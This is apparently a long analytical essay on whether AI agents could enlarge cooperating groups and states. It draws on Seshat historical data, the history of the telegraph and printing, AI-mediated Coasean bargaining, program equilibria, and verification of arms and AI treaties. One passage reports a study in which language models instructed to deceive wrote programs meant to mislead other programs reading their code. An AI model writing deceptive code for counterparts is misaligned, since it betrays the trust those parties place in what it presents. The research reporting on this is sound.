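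Shin, Price and colleagues (2020), in *Scale and information-processing thresholds in Holocene social evolution*, analysed 285 polities from 30 regions, from the Neolithic to just before industrialisation. They used nine scores that Peter Turchin, one of Seshat's founders, and his colleagues had derived from 51 variables. Four of the scores measure scale: population, territory, the population of the capital, and the number of levels in the hierarchy. Three others cover writing, texts and money, which Shin and colleagues treat as the core of a society's capacity to process information.

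They then used principal component analysis, which finds the combinations of scores along which societies differ most. The first combination accounts for 77% of the variation and is close to an average of all nine scores, since bigger societies also tend to have more writing, money and government. The second accounts for only 6%, but it is more interesting because it rises when writing and money develop faster than size, and falls when size grows faster.

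As the first score rises, the average second score falls, then rises, then falls again. It would stay flat if societies developed evenly. The pattern means that, on average, societies first got bigger, then got better at keeping records and handling money, and then got bigger again. Shin and colleagues call the first turning point the Scale Threshold, beyond which a society seems to have trouble growing unless it improves its record-keeping. They call the second the Information Threshold, after which a society can grow again.

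The Kansai region of Japan fits the pattern well. Around AD 400 it was just short of the Information Threshold, and its rulers were trying to make communication regular. It had crossed the threshold by 500. By 600 it had a national treasury, a Chinese-style script and a formal law code, and the dominant clan controlled far more land than before. *The cultural evolution and ecology of institutions* adds some support from failures, describing many societies that shrank because they did not develop new institutions to control larger areas.

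The Americas fit less well. Most American societies in the sample never reached the Scale Threshold, and Shin and colleagues suspect this was because they had no animals that could carry riders or heavy loads. On this account, they lacked writing because they stayed small, not the other way round. The Inca did cross the Information Threshold, but with an extremely low score for information processing. They kept records on knotted cords, and by Taagepera's measure they ruled two million square kilometres. So the limit is quite flexible, and Shin and colleagues themselves call the thresholds elastic and porous.

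They also say that their main results come from looking at graphs rather than from a formal test. The sample leaves out the Maya and the Aztecs, both obvious cases to check.

If today's states are again limited by how much information they can handle, AI should raise that limit, as writing and money once did. The study can't show that states face such a limit now. Modern states are far past the Information Threshold, the data stop before the telegraph, and Seshat's measures were designed for premodern societies, so they might not detect a further threshold if there were one. Societies also grew before they improved their records, which suggests that better tools might not enlarge a state that has no other reason to grow.

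### War as the driver

In *Disentangling the evolutionary drivers of social complexity* (2022), Turchin, Whitehouse and colleagues tested which features of a society in one century predict its growth in the next. Their sample covered 373 societies in 35 regions, from 9600 BC to AD 1900.

One study tested 17 possible drivers, including irrigation, trade, money, class division, belief in punishing gods, information systems and warfare, in more than 100,000 combinations. It compared them using the Akaike information criterion, a score that rewards a good fit and penalises extra variables. The criterion favoured farming and warfare. Information systems, the driver closest to what AI might improve, had at most a weak effect that could easily be due to chance.

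The size of a society in the next century, in their best model, is

−0.24 + 1.2S − 0.04S² + 0.10A + 0.00002Y + 0.16W

plus random noise. S is its present size, on a scale where one more unit means ten times as large. A is the farm yield in tonnes per hectare, and Y is the number of years since the region took up farming. W stands for iron weapons and cavalry, and goes from 0 to 2 when both arrive. That adds 0.32 in the first century, which roughly doubles a society's size. An extra tonne per hectare adds about a quarter. The S² term slows growth as societies get larger, so they settle at a new level instead of growing forever.

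Models that combined farming with trade, public works and information, but left out war, did much worse. They were 23 to 63 points worse on the criterion, and a gap of 10 normally means that the losing model has essentially no support. An earlier simulation gave a similar result. *War, space, and the evolution of Old World complex societies* (Turchin, Currie and colleagues, 2013) predicted where large states would appear in Africa and Eurasia between 1500 BC and AD 1500. The model explained 65% of the variation with the spread of military technology included and 16% without it.

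The link between military technology and large states doesn't seem to arise because large states invent better weapons. Stateless people on the steppes north of the Black Sea invented mounted warfare, and agrarian empires then had to rush to acquire horses. *Rise of the war machines*, another analysis of Seshat, found that military technology advanced with world population, contact between regions, and enabling inventions such as iron and riding, while the size of individual states played no major role. Hawaii is close to a natural experiment. Several chiefdoms divided the islands among themselves until Western arms arrived in the late eighteenth century, and one ruler, Kamehameha, soon used them to conquer the rest.

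The proposed mechanism is competition, in which states that are small or badly organised lose wars and disappear. If that is right, AI will affect states mainly through weapons and rivalry, rather than by making translation and contracts cheaper. Cavalry and gunpowder favoured states that could use them on a large scale, but AI weapons might not if they mainly help small countries defend themselves. It is also unclear whether future armies will need many people.

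The great empires appeared 300 to 400 years after cavalry did, and Europe's colonial empires appeared about as long after effective gunpowder weapons. AI is spreading much faster than horses did, but unchanged borders after a few years would still be almost no evidence about its eventual effect on the size of states.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Better records could make larger states feasible without giving anyone a reason to build them, while the threat of conquest supplies that reason. Turchin's later work is compatible with both explanations. Sandeford, Turchin and colleagues (2026) argue in a preprint, *Social complexity promotes cooperation and functional integration in large-scale societies*, that institutional rules have to replace personal knowledge as people come into contact with more others. In their model, complexity grows with the sixth root of population,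 so a society a million times as populous needs about ten times the complexity. This modest requirement fits the idea that institutions permit growth rather than drive it.

Around 600 BC, Persia had both relay stations and cavalry. Taagepera mentions both but mainly credits the administrators for Persia's growth, while Turchin and colleagues credit the cavalry. States have made only a few such jumps in size in five thousand years, so it is hard to say with much confidence which mattered more in any particular case.

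### How far to trust the databank

The strongest evidence against Seshat comes from a dispute about religion. In 2019 several of the researchers who built it reported in *Nature* that belief in moralising gods appeared only after societies had passed about a million people. Beheim, Atkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Treatment of missing data determined conclusions regarding moralizing gods*, showed that 61% of the data points on such beliefs were missing, and that the original analysis had treated all of these as societies without moralising gods. When they left the missing cases out, the beliefs appeared before the large societies did. The original team retracted the paper, and Retraction Watch reports that they accepted that the findings were less robust than they had claimed. But *Testing the Big Gods hypothesis with global historical data*, their reanalysis of an expanded databank, concludes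 that correcting the errors doesn't significantly change the main findings.

Turchin and colleagues filled gaps in their 2022 data by multiple imputation, a standard method that estimates each missing value several times, so the mistake of 2019 doesn't carry over directly. Another of Beheim's criticisms may be more relevant to group size. When an empire conquered a region, the 2019 dataset listed the region with the empire's population. The recorded population of the Deccan in India therefore rose from a few thousand to around 20 million within a century. This isn't exactly wrong, since the Deccan did come under a much larger state, but no society there grew a thousandfold. A dataset that records conquest as sudden growth could easily make war look like the main cause of growth.

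Scholars also disagree about what counts as territory. Taagepera puts the Aztec empire at 220,000 square kilometres in 1520, while Turchin and colleagues say that the Mexica, who led it, controlled less than 30,000. Presumably only the larger figure includes tributary towns, but a sevenfold gap for a fairly recent and well-documented state is a reason to doubt the figures for 2000 BC.

*The two types of society* applied a different clustering method to Seshat and largely reproduced earlier results. This is reassuring about the methods but not the data, since any errors in Seshat would affect both analyses. Cliodynamics, the field that models history mathematically, depends considerably on this one source. *Cliodynamics in indexed scientific literature (2003–2026)* (Díaz-Téllez and Mejía-Ríos, 2026) reviewed 127 works in the field and found that about 30% engage with Seshat and that Turchin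 is an author of about 35%. It also reports a more basic objection from historians, that reducing the past to a few variables leaves out chance and context. Turchin replies that the laws of thermodynamics hold even though molecules move chaotically. The comparison is partly fair, but there have been far fewer empires than there are molecules in a litre of gas, so chance events are less likely to average out.

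### What cheaper messages did

Before 1866, news of cotton prices in Liverpool took around ten days to reach New York by steamship. The first lasting transatlantic telegraph cable cut this to about a day. The economist Claudia Steinwender compared daily prices and shipments before and after the cable, and found that the gap between prices in the two cities shrank and became steadier. Merchants also shipped more cotton on average, because they could match their shipments to the latest news of British demand.

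This didn't require anyone to join a larger firm or state. The cable lowered a transaction cost for people who were mostly trading with one another already. It didn't solve the commitment problem, since traders still relied on courts and reputations to make a Liverpool buyer pay. If AI agents are like the telegraph, they should widen markets without creating a larger political community.

Taagepera thinks the telegraph could hold huge empires together because its messages were almost instant. His own figures make that hard to accept as a general explanation. The British Empire already covered 23 million square kilometres in 1850, about two-thirds of its eventual peak, 20 years before a submarine cable linked Britain directly with India. Spain ruled nearly 14 million square kilometres in 1780, relying on sailing ships. Most of Britain's colonies left the empire in the decades after 1945, even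 though London could reach them by telephone, radio and aeroplane. Faster messages may have helped officials run the empire, but they also helped its opponents organise and didn't make Indians want British rule.

Printing divided some groups and helped form others. Martin Luther's pamphlets spread across Germany within a few years of 1517, and western Europe's single church broke apart. The economist Jared Rubin found that cities with a press by 1500 were more likely to become Protestant. He used each city's distance from Mainz, where Gutenberg had worked, to check that the press itself mattered and not just the kind of city that acquired one.

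Printers also needed more customers than the few who read Latin, so they published in the languages people spoke, usually settling on one dialect of each. The historian Benedict Anderson argued that this is how people who would never meet, and who might barely have understood one another's speech, came to think of themselves as one nation. His argument is an interpretation, not a test, but the pattern it describes is plausible. The printing press weakened a community that stretched across Europe while strengthening communities larger than a province. Perhaps this depended on where the language boundaries lay. AI translation would blur those boundaries, so there is no strong reason to expect it to strengthen national communities as printing did. The weakening of the Europe-wide community depended less on those boundaries.

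### The internet that was going to weaken the state

In the 1990s many people expected the internet to disperse power. Nicholas Negroponte, who ran the Media Lab at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, predicted in *Being Digital* (1995) that the nation state would evaporate. John Perry Barlow, a lyricist and internet activist, told governments in a 1996 declaration that they had no sovereignty online. James Dale Davidson and William Rees-Mogg argued in *The Sovereign Individual* (1997) that once people could earn and store money in encrypted form anywhere in the world, governments would struggle to tax them, and large states would lose their income and their hold on the rich.

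So far, the internet hasn't broken up large states or organisations. Only a handful of new states have appeared since it spread, such as East Timor, Montenegro and South Sudan, and the internet doesn't explain any of them very well. Governments still collect taxes, and China's government filters a network that was supposed to be beyond anyone's control. A few companies came to dominate online search, shopping and social life.

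In 2020, a Stanford working group led by the political scientist Francis Fukuyama tried to explain this concentration. One cause it gave was the network effect, in which people join the service their friends already use and so make it more useful to the next person. Large platforms also collect more data, which they can use to improve their services and move into new markets. Once a company has paid for the software, another user costs it almost nothing. Spreading fixed costs over more people also favoured large countries in Alesina and Spolaore's model, but size has far weaker drawbacks for platforms because people can use the same search engine without having to agree on matters such as foreign policy.

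The forecasters saw that the network was built with no centre and no owner, and assumed that power over it would be dispersed too. People who expect AI agents to free individuals from large organisations may be making a similar mistake, if a few firms own the models behind the agents. But this is only one forecast, and it was partly right, because it did become much easier to publish and organise without anyone's permission. Researchers still disagree about how social media affected political division.

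What kind of group regained its scale is also debatable. Facebook has about three billion users under one set of rules, and its owner employs fewer than 100,000 people. But the users mostly don't make sacrifices for joint gains, so they are a cooperating group only in a very weak sense, if at all.

### Where the analogy gives out

*Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) argues that this kind of history is the right guide to AI. It groups large models with print, markets and bureaucracies, which all condense what many people know into a form that others can use, and denies that the models are intelligent agents. A buyer can respond to the price of copper without knowing why a mine has closed. Similarly, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a cover letter is indirectly drawing on thousands of earlier applicants.

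This view leads Farrell and colleagues to ask whether large models will make cultures more alike or more fragmented. The sociologist Max Weber feared that markets and bureaucracies would make everything alike, while John Stuart Mill hoped that trade would introduce people to other ways of life and make them less inclined to fight. Large models are most accurate about whatever is most common in their training data, which pushes towards sameness. Farrell and colleagues think designers could counteract this, for instance by having models with different perspectives debate one another, but they leave the question open. If cultures did become more alike, Alesina and Spolaore's reasoning implies that larger states would be easier to sustain because their citizens would differ less, though many people would not welcome that route to larger states.

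The comparison with print and prices works well for a chatbot that summarises but less well for AI agents that carry out tasks, because a price can help a baker decide how much flour to buy but can't do the baking. Farrell and colleagues set more agent-like systems aside as a matter for the future, but some now exist, as firms like Pointhound show.

Earlier machines replaced workers only in particular tasks. Looms replaced weavers, and electronic computers replaced clerks who calculated by hand. The displaced workers mostly found other tasks that still needed doing, and rulers still needed them as taxpayers and soldiers. No earlier tool could do most of what cooperating people do, including the bargaining, planning and supervising that hold an organisation together.

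In the societies that Seshat covers, population, armies and output generally rose and fell together, and no statistical method can estimate what happens when one changes without the others if that never happened. This is a bigger problem than gaps in the data, because better data wouldn't fix it. The databank has no precedent for a state that could field an army and run a treasury with very few people, and Turchin's equation has no term for it.

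## Whether AI can make agreements among many parties cheap and binding

Earlier tools helped people send messages and keep accounts, but people still had to do the bargaining. If AI agents take over the bargaining, many agreements that are now too much trouble to arrange might become worthwhile, which is the strongest argument for expecting larger groups to be able to cooperate.

Making and keeping an agreement takes five steps: finding the people concerned, learning what each of them wants, working out terms, checking that everyone keeps to them, and dealing with anyone who doesn't. Easier bargaining is of little use if nobody can enforce the result, so the step that is hardest for a large group matters most.

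| Step | What AI would do | What works so far | Cost as more people join |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find partners | Search offers and profiles constantly | Searching for products and jobs, with mistakes | Low per search, but messages pile up |
| State preferences | Interview people or infer their wishes from past choices | Reading a written description of someone's tastes | Rises in step with numbers |
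| Bargain | Haggle through agents or a neutral mediator | Mostly small trials | Fewer conversations, but more people who can refuse |
| Verify | Check records and images for breaches | Satellite images of large sites, much less for software | Rises with the people and places to watch |
| Enforce | Release deposits, settle disputes, run binding programs | Games between two programs | Low where a court exists, otherwise unsolved |

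### Finding partners and learning what they want

People usually want to get haggling over with. An AI agent has no such reason to hurry, so it could have started bargaining in January 2026 over a rental for the summer of 2027. The economists Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues point out in *The Coasean Singularity?* that an agent can also collect many quotes at once.

Agents could also make it practical to use better ways of matching people. In one well-known method, deferred acceptance, each applicant applies to her favourite employer, and employers provisionally keep the best applicants they have seen. Rejected applicants try their next choice until nobody has anywhere left to apply. In the end, no applicant and employer would both prefer each other to their own matches. With 1,000 applicants and 1,000 jobs, this takes at most a million applications, which a computer can easily process. People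 don't want to rank 1,000 jobs, but Shahidi and colleagues think an agent could produce the ranking from a description of what its owner likes.

How well this works depends on how complicated the owner's wishes are. Someone selling a house mostly wants a high price and a quick sale. A buyer may care about dozens of things, from the commute to the windows, and small errors about each add up. Large groups mostly need to agree on matters like school curricula and planning rules, which, like buying a house, involve many separate preferences.

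Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* describes an AI system that privately interviews between 3 and 300 people, maps where they agree, and revises a proposal until most of them can accept it. It also describes giving each person an AI delegate. The delegates negotiate through a neutral system that receives private information without passing it on, so an inventor who fears being copied might tell it details that he would not tell an investor.

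A mediator can also deal with each person separately, so no two of them have to talk to each other. But Forethought concedes that people will sometimes do better by misleading the mediator, and that no design can prevent this entirely without giving up many good deals. Forethought considers the interviewing tool fairly feasible now, but says that the security needed for high-stakes negotiation doesn't exist yet.

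### Ten thousand residents and a factory

Krier's *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* makes the optimistic case most fully. Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind but wrote the essay in a personal capacity, starts from another of Coase's arguments, that a polluter and a neighbour could settle their conflict privately if bargaining were cheap. Because bargaining is expensive, governments impose blanket rules that treat trivial and intolerable harms alike.

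Krier imagines that everyone has an agent that knows them well. Yours might know that you tolerate loud music on Saturdays but not on Sundays, and that your child has asthma. When a delivery truck's agent plans a route, it sees a higher price for driving down your street, and either pays you and your neighbours or chooses another way. If a neighbour is in labour, the price drops to zero and the street clears for her.

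Krier's most important example for group size is a factory that wants to increase its emissions near 10,000 residents. Today the residents would struggle to organise, and the factory might well pollute more without paying them. In Krier's account, their AI agents almost instantly form a coalition, which he compares to a trade union, and set a single price for accepting the pollution.

He gives no figures, so suppose the extra production is worth $5 million to the factory and the pollution costs the average resident $300, or $3 million in all. A ban would waste the $2 million difference. Any payment between $3 million and $5 million would leave the factory better off and the residents better off on average. But if bringing in each resident took $250 worth of meetings and legal advice, organising would cost $2.5 million, more than the deal would gain. The deal would be worth making if agents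 did that work for a few cents per resident.

This would be a real increase in cooperation. Ten thousand people who were not previously a group, and who share little except the air, would together give something up for a joint gain.

### What could still stop the deal

If all 10,000 residents have to consent, any one of them can hold out for the whole $2 million. Even if each resident has a 99.9% chance of being reasonable, the chance that all of them are is about 1 in 22,000. Faster negotiation doesn't help, because the problem is the number of people who can say no.

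Krier discusses hold-outs using the example of a developer who wants to put up an ugly building. The homeowners form a bargaining club, and each privately enters the lowest payment he would accept. Software turns these figures into one take-it-or-leave-it offer, with the same payment for every member. Exaggerating his minimum therefore doesn't raise a member's own payment, but it might prevent the deal.

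In the factory example, the most the club could get is $500 each. But a resident whose child has asthma might have a real loss of $2,000. If everyone must be paid the same amount, satisfying her would take $2,000 each, or $20 million in total. Either she has a veto and the deal fails, or the club overrules her and she ends up $1,500 worse off. The factory could instead pay people according to the losses they claim, but then everyone has a reason to exaggerate. Medical records might settle who has asthma, but they can't show how much someone values the view.

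Krier proposes two further remedies. People who name extreme prices would pay a regular percentage of whatever they claim, and a group that blocks a deal would have to compensate everyone who loses by it. At 2% a year, claiming $2 million would cost $40,000 and claiming $300 would cost $6. This might work quite well, but a levy on people who refuse a deal is a tax. A government, or something very like one, would have to impose it, because a voluntary club can't tax people who never joined.

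Differences in the quality of people's agents look like a smaller problem. Krier expects that a billionaire's agent will eventually be no better than anyone else's, as with phones, and suggests vouchers for poorer people until then. Shahidi and colleagues are less sure, because an agent's performance may depend on how much computing power it uses, though they expect diminishing returns. A factory with $5 million at stake could sensibly spend $50,000 on its agent, while a resident with $300 at stake might spend $5. But 10,000 such residents could pool their money and spend $50,000 too. People are most exposed when they bargain alone, or when their agent belongs to the platform they are dealing with and steers them towards that platform's products.

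The starting rights matter a great deal. If the law lets the factory pollute, the residents can offer at most $3 million to stop it, which is less than the $5 million the factory would give up, so it pollutes and pays them nothing. The air is equally dirty whoever holds the right, but the residents are up to $5 million poorer without it. Krier accepts this, and adds that poor people may sell their rights cheaply because they need the cash. He would start from the rights already settled in law and leave changes to democratic politics, which he hopes agents will improve. He would decide some matters, such as the character of a neighbourhood, by equal votes instead of money.

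If the factory has the right to pollute, residents can also free-ride. Suppose the pollution does $800 of harm to each resident, so they ought to pay the factory a little over $500 each to stop. A resident who stays out of the deal saves her $500 and breathes the same clean air. An agent perfectly loyal to her would advise her to stay out, and every other resident's agent would give the same advice. The usual solution is to make everyone pay, which again takes a government.

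### When everyone has an agent

Some transaction costs are useful because they show that people are serious. A carefully written job application used to suggest that the applicant wanted the job. When AI can write a thousand applications, employers have more to read and learn less from each. A reader of Krier's essay raised this objection, and Shahidi and colleagues treat such congestion as one of the main reasons agents that help each user might not help the market as a whole.

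Sellers will adapt too. Prices still vary a good deal online, although many economists expected the internet to drive every shop to the same low price by making comparison easy. If agents become very good at comparing prices, firms will have more reason to hide the real price among fees and options. Agents may also find each buyer exactly the product that suits her, which would give her less reason to switch when the price goes up.

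Fake participants would be a particular problem for large coalitions. One person can run many agents, so the factory might end up negotiating with 30,000 supposed residents of a town of 10,000. Platforms could require proof that each agent belongs to a different human, which one company already offers by scanning people's irises. Platforms could also charge for each message or application. Both remedies deliberately restore some of the effort and expense that agents removed, and both need an operator whom everyone trusts. Shahidi and colleagues leave open whether people gain overall.

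### The promise no court can enforce

Krier still wants the state to enforce contracts, property rights and criminal law. If a trucking company agrees to pay for using a street and then doesn't, for example, he wants a court to make it pay. He expects the state to do much less of everything else, though it would also have to prevent attacks with weapons such as engineered pathogens, since nobody can bargain with a person who only wants to cause harm.

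But the state may not keep its own promises. Krier calls this the "political Coase theorem" problem, a term he takes from the economist Daron Acemoglu. It is the commitment problem with a ruler as one of the parties. A ruler may promise to tax a factory's profits instead of seizing it, but once the owners have invested, he can seize it anyway because no court is above him. Expecting this, the owners don't invest.

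Krier replies that agents would make abuses more visible. When prices and payments are public, theft is harder to hide and loses a ruler more support, and automated audits could catch corruption early. That should help against officials who steal in secret, but much less against a government that breaks its promises openly. In Spolaore's example of a country whose centre pays its outer regions to stay, the regions would know at once that the money had stopped but would have no way to get it back.

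Krier's scheme therefore works inside a group that already exists. Within a country, it could produce many coalitions that are now too expensive to organise. Krier doesn't explain how two countries could come under one set of rules, though he hopes that methods people first use for parking disputes might eventually help with conflicts between states.

### Promises that other programs can read

Computer science offers a way to make some promises binding without a court. The standard illustration is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose once, without knowing the other's choice, whether to cooperate or defect. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, use the traditional payoffs, with A's listed first:

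| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 5 by defecting and only 3 by cooperating. If B defects, A gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. So A defects whatever B does. B reasons the same way, so they get 1 each when they could have had 3 each.

Suppose each player instead submits a computer program that can read the other player's program before it chooses. In Tennenholtz (2004), *Program Equilibrium*, both submit the instruction "if the other program is identical to this one, cooperate; otherwise defect". The two programs match, so both cooperate and each player gets 3. If A submits any other program, B's program defects and A gets at most 1. Neither player can gain by switching, even though they meet only once and no court is involved. Tennenholtz calls this a program equilibrium.

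He also extends the result to any number of players. Each program checks all the others, and if one player has submitted something different, the rest hold that player to the lowest payoff they can force. This threat lets them sustain any outcome that gives every player at least that minimum. Comparing texts takes so little computation that the amount would hardly matter even with thousands of players.

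The programs have to be identical, so if one programmer adds a harmless line, two equally cooperative programs will defect against each other. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) instead uses programs that search for a logical proof that the other side will cooperate. Two programs can find such proofs about each other even if their code differs. But it may be impossible to prove anything useful about a large neural network.

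A program can also run the other program to see what it does. In *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018), the program cooperates outright with a small probability. Otherwise, it simulates its opponent and cooperates if the opponent does. The simulated opponent may simulate the first program in turn, and so on, until one of them cooperates outright. If the small probability is 10%, two such programs stop after nine simulations on average.

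*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) shows that with three players this process may never end, because each simulation starts more than one new one on average. With a 10% chance of stopping, each simulation starts an average of 1.8 more, so after ten rounds more than 350 are running on average.

It also becomes hard to know whom to punish. In their example, three players who all cooperate get 6 each. If Player 2 defects, it gets 11, or 8 if Player 3 defects in response. Player 2's payoff falls below 6 only if Player 1 also punishes it. But if Player 1's program simulates one of the others at random and that player defects, the program can't tell whether the player defected first or was punishing the other one.

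Cooper and colleagues solve both problems by giving every program the same stream of random numbers, which lets the programs agree on how many rounds of simulation to run. The method works for any number of players, but it can require a lot of computation. If the programs follow it literally, five rounds take each program about a thousand runs with three players and more than ten billion with a hundred. Storing results instead of repeating the work should reduce the hundred-player figure to about 500.

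Language models may be able to predict what a program will do by reading its code instead of simulating it. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) proposes using them as approximate interpreters. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner gave models the code of 239 programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. The best model was right 88% of the time. If its errors are independent, it would judge all of ten partners correctly 28% of the time. Newer models presumably do better, but even at 99% accuracy, the chance of judging all of a hundred partners correctly is 37%.

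Models also wrote programs that played against each other. Models instructed to deceive wrote programs meant to mislead their readers, but gained only moderately from it. In a simulation of which types would spread over time, populations of cooperators and populations of deceivers were each stable in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In a more complicated coin-collecting game, models that simply maximised their own score took over. All these games had two players, who could read all of each other's code.

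For people to rely on such promises through their agents, each side must also know that the program it read is the one that will act, and special hardware can provide evidence of this by certifying which code is running. The owner must not be able to override the agent or use a second agent to undo what the first one promised. The program must also control whatever the deal is about. It can hold and release a deposit, for example, but it can't make a farmer leave water in the river.

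Within those limits, the idea suits digital payments and services well. ARIA, a British research agency, plans public contests with multi-million-pound prize funds for tools that let agents trust one another, according to its *Scaling Trust programme thesis*. Marro's *Benchmarking automated mechanism design* describes an ARIA-funded project on whether agents that don't trust each other can design and follow such protocols themselves.

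### Checking on rival states

Governments can't rely on a court either, and they control any computer that might run a binding program. Agreements between rivals usually last because each side can detect the other's cheating in time to respond. If AI made such detection much easier, it might allow agreements that cover far more people than any one state. A treaty between the United States and China would cover about 1.7 billion people, though only two governments would need to sign it.

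Recent experience with nuclear arms control is discouraging. New START, the last treaty limiting the American and Russian arsenals, relied on inspectors visiting bases in person. Russia suspended its participation, and the treaty expired in February 2026. The Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections Without Inspectors*, by Morić and Korda (2025), proposes a replacement that uses remote sensing. The two sides would cooperate to make their forces visible from a distance, so each could quickly notice a significant build-up without sending inspectors.

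*Eyes in the Sky* (Korda, 2026) recounts how researchers without access to government secrets used satellite images to discover 320 new missile silos in China in 2021. But an image of a closed silo doesn't show how many warheads are inside, and warheads in storage are even harder to count. Another analysis from the Federation of American Scientists notes that inspecting every warhead in person would be expensive for the inspecting country and disruptive for the host. Verification therefore becomes more expensive as a treaty covers more.

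Agreements about AI are harder to verify, because satellite images may reveal a large data centre but not what it is computing. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, conclude that many of the ideal technical tools aren't feasible yet. They are still hopeful, because physical access, such as inspecting data centres, can often replace those tools. Verification would then depend on the kind of access governments have recently been refusing in the nuclear case.

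*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes six layers of checks, so that one can catch what another misses. It also discusses some remaining difficulties, such as how inspectors would detect hidden flaws in very large numbers of chips and account for computing that someone runs more than once. Another is that an AI system may give slightly different answers to the same question, so a mismatch doesn't prove cheating. Whistleblowers could fill some gaps, but they need protection from their own governments.

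Better monitoring can also deter governments from making an agreement. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025) describes a secret committee that considered limits on weapons in space for President Kennedy in 1962. Defence officials worried that foreign inspectors near American spacecraft would learn about the country's spy satellites. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) calls this problem the transparency-security trade-off, and criticises recent work on new technology for focusing almost entirely on the benefits of transparency.

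AI might ease this trade-off by letting a government show that it had kept to a limit without revealing anything else. In one of Forethought's designs, an AI auditor examines all of a country's or company's records, answers only the questions that both sides agreed on beforehand, and then deletes the data. Forethought considers this technically difficult because both sides would have to be sure that the auditor was neutral and leaked nothing. Whether a government has breached a treaty also sometimes depends on how the treaty is interpreted, and the two governments might not accept an AI's interpretation.

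Verification is also not always the main obstacle to an agreement. The Aerospace Corporation (2024) reviewed past attempts to limit weapons in space and found that verification was often blamed when political and strategic disagreements had done more to stall the talks. In such cases, better verification tools would remove an excuse but would not resolve the disagreements.

The United States and China announced a dialogue on AI in September 2026. A dialogue doesn't by itself limit what either country may build, so there is nothing to verify unless the talks lead to agreed limits. Even New START, which had both limits and inspections, lapsed.

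### Who would benefit first

Making agreements easier also helps people who agree to do harm. Suppose five cement companies want to fix prices at the expense of 10,000 builders. They can already find one another and discuss terms, but each is tempted to undercut the others in secret, and the authorities might find out. An AI auditor that checked every company's sales and revealed nothing to outsiders would help with both problems. Forethought lists collusion between companies among the main dangers of its proposals, along with crime and coups.

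The builders, unlike the cement companies, could meet openly, but there are too many of them to organise, and each is tempted to free-ride. Cheap agents would save them far more than they would save the cement companies, which already employ lawyers. This is the best reason to think that AI will favour large groups, and Krier relies on it when he says that agents would give a voice to people whose small individual losses are now ignored.

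So it matters which tools arrive first. Forethought ranks its designs roughly by how achievable they are, with group discussion near the top and confidential monitoring at the bottom. That order favours the builders, but Forethought also expects businesses to adopt these tools before governments and the wider public, and warns that the computing may be expensive enough to favour the rich at first.

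The order of adoption seems likely to matter more. Five cement companies can start using a new tool within a week, while 10,000 builders have to hear about it, trust it and join. Agents can make joining almost effortless, but some builders will still stay out and get the lower prices anyway. To deal with these free-riders, the builders would still need a law or a compulsory levy. The cement companies need neither, since they will notice if one of the five stays out.

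## Whether rulers and owners will still need many people

Cheap AI bargaining agents help people who have something to bargain with. For most people that is their labour, and governments and companies make concessions to them partly because they need that labour. Some writers expect AI to remove this need. If it does, millions of people could still cooperate as a group, but people with power would have little reason to keep the group together.

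The argument has four steps:

1. Rulers and owners share power and wealth with many people because they need workers, soldiers and officials.
2. AI and robots can do the work of all three.
3. Rulers can then stay in power with the support of far fewer people.
4. The group that actually cooperates therefore shrinks, even if a larger one is feasible.

History can help show whether rulers shared because they needed people. The claim that machines will be able to replace nearly everyone is a forecast, and most people who make the argument assume it to ask what would follow.

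### How many supporters a ruler has to please

Selectorate theory, which Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and three other political scientists set out in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003), explains how a ruler's policies depend on the number of people he must please. The selectorate is everyone with at least a potential say in who rules. The winning coalition is the smallest group of supporters that can keep the ruler in power. It might be half the voters in a democracy and a few hundred officers in a military dictatorship.

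Suppose a ruler has a budget of $16 billion and a selectorate of ten million, which is the whole population. He can spend the money on public services, which benefit everyone, or give cash to his supporters. Spending G billion dollars on services is worth 1,000 × √G dollars to each person, so each extra billion adds less than the one before.

If a ruler needs four million supporters, a billion dollars in cash comes to $250 each. They value extra services more than extra cash until he is spending $4 billion on services. After that, they value extra cash more. If he needs only 400 supporters, a billion dollars in cash comes to $2.5 million each, and he has little reason to provide services.

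The ruler doesn't have to give away the rest of the budget either. A rival who needs four million supporters could offer the same services plus $3,000 each. But a supporter who deserts the ruler has only a 40% chance of being among the four million the rival ends up rewarding, so the cash is worth $1,200 to him on average, and the ruler can keep him by paying that much. If each side needs 400 supporters, the rival could promise them $40 million each, but a deserter's chance of being included is then 1 in 25,000, so $1,600 is enough to keep him loyal.

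| Supporters needed | Spent on services | Cash per supporter | Left for the ruler | Value of services to each person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 million | $16 billion | $0 | $0 | $4,000 |
| 4 million | $4 billion | $1,200 | $7.2 billion | $2,000 |
| 400,000 | $40 million | $1,596 | $15.3 billion | $200 |
| 400 | $40 | $1,600 | Almost $16 billion | $0.20 |

Even the supporters do worse as the coalition shrinks. Each gets $4,000 in services and cash in the first row and about $1,600 in the last, so they have a reason to resist the change. This holds only if they are interchangeable. If the 400 were irreplaceable generals, they could demand millions.

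In the theory, a country's institutions, such as its election laws, determine the coalition's size, so automation alone doesn't shrink it. A country could automate every job and still hold elections that a government can't win without half the voters. Automation would shrink the coalition only if someone changed or ignored those laws and AI made that easier to get away with.

A ruler who depends on a small coalition can still have a large cooperating group. In the last row, ten million people may still be paying the taxes that make up the $16 billion. Medieval kings depended on a few hundred nobles and ruled millions of peasants. In Alesina and colleagues' model, rulers who could ignore most of their subjects preferred larger countries, because every subject paid tax. The cooperating group shrinks only if the ruler can do without people's taxes and labour as well as their support. If machines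 earned the $16 billion, the same ten million people might still live in the country, but most of them would contribute nothing to that sum.

### What happened when armies needed fewer soldiers

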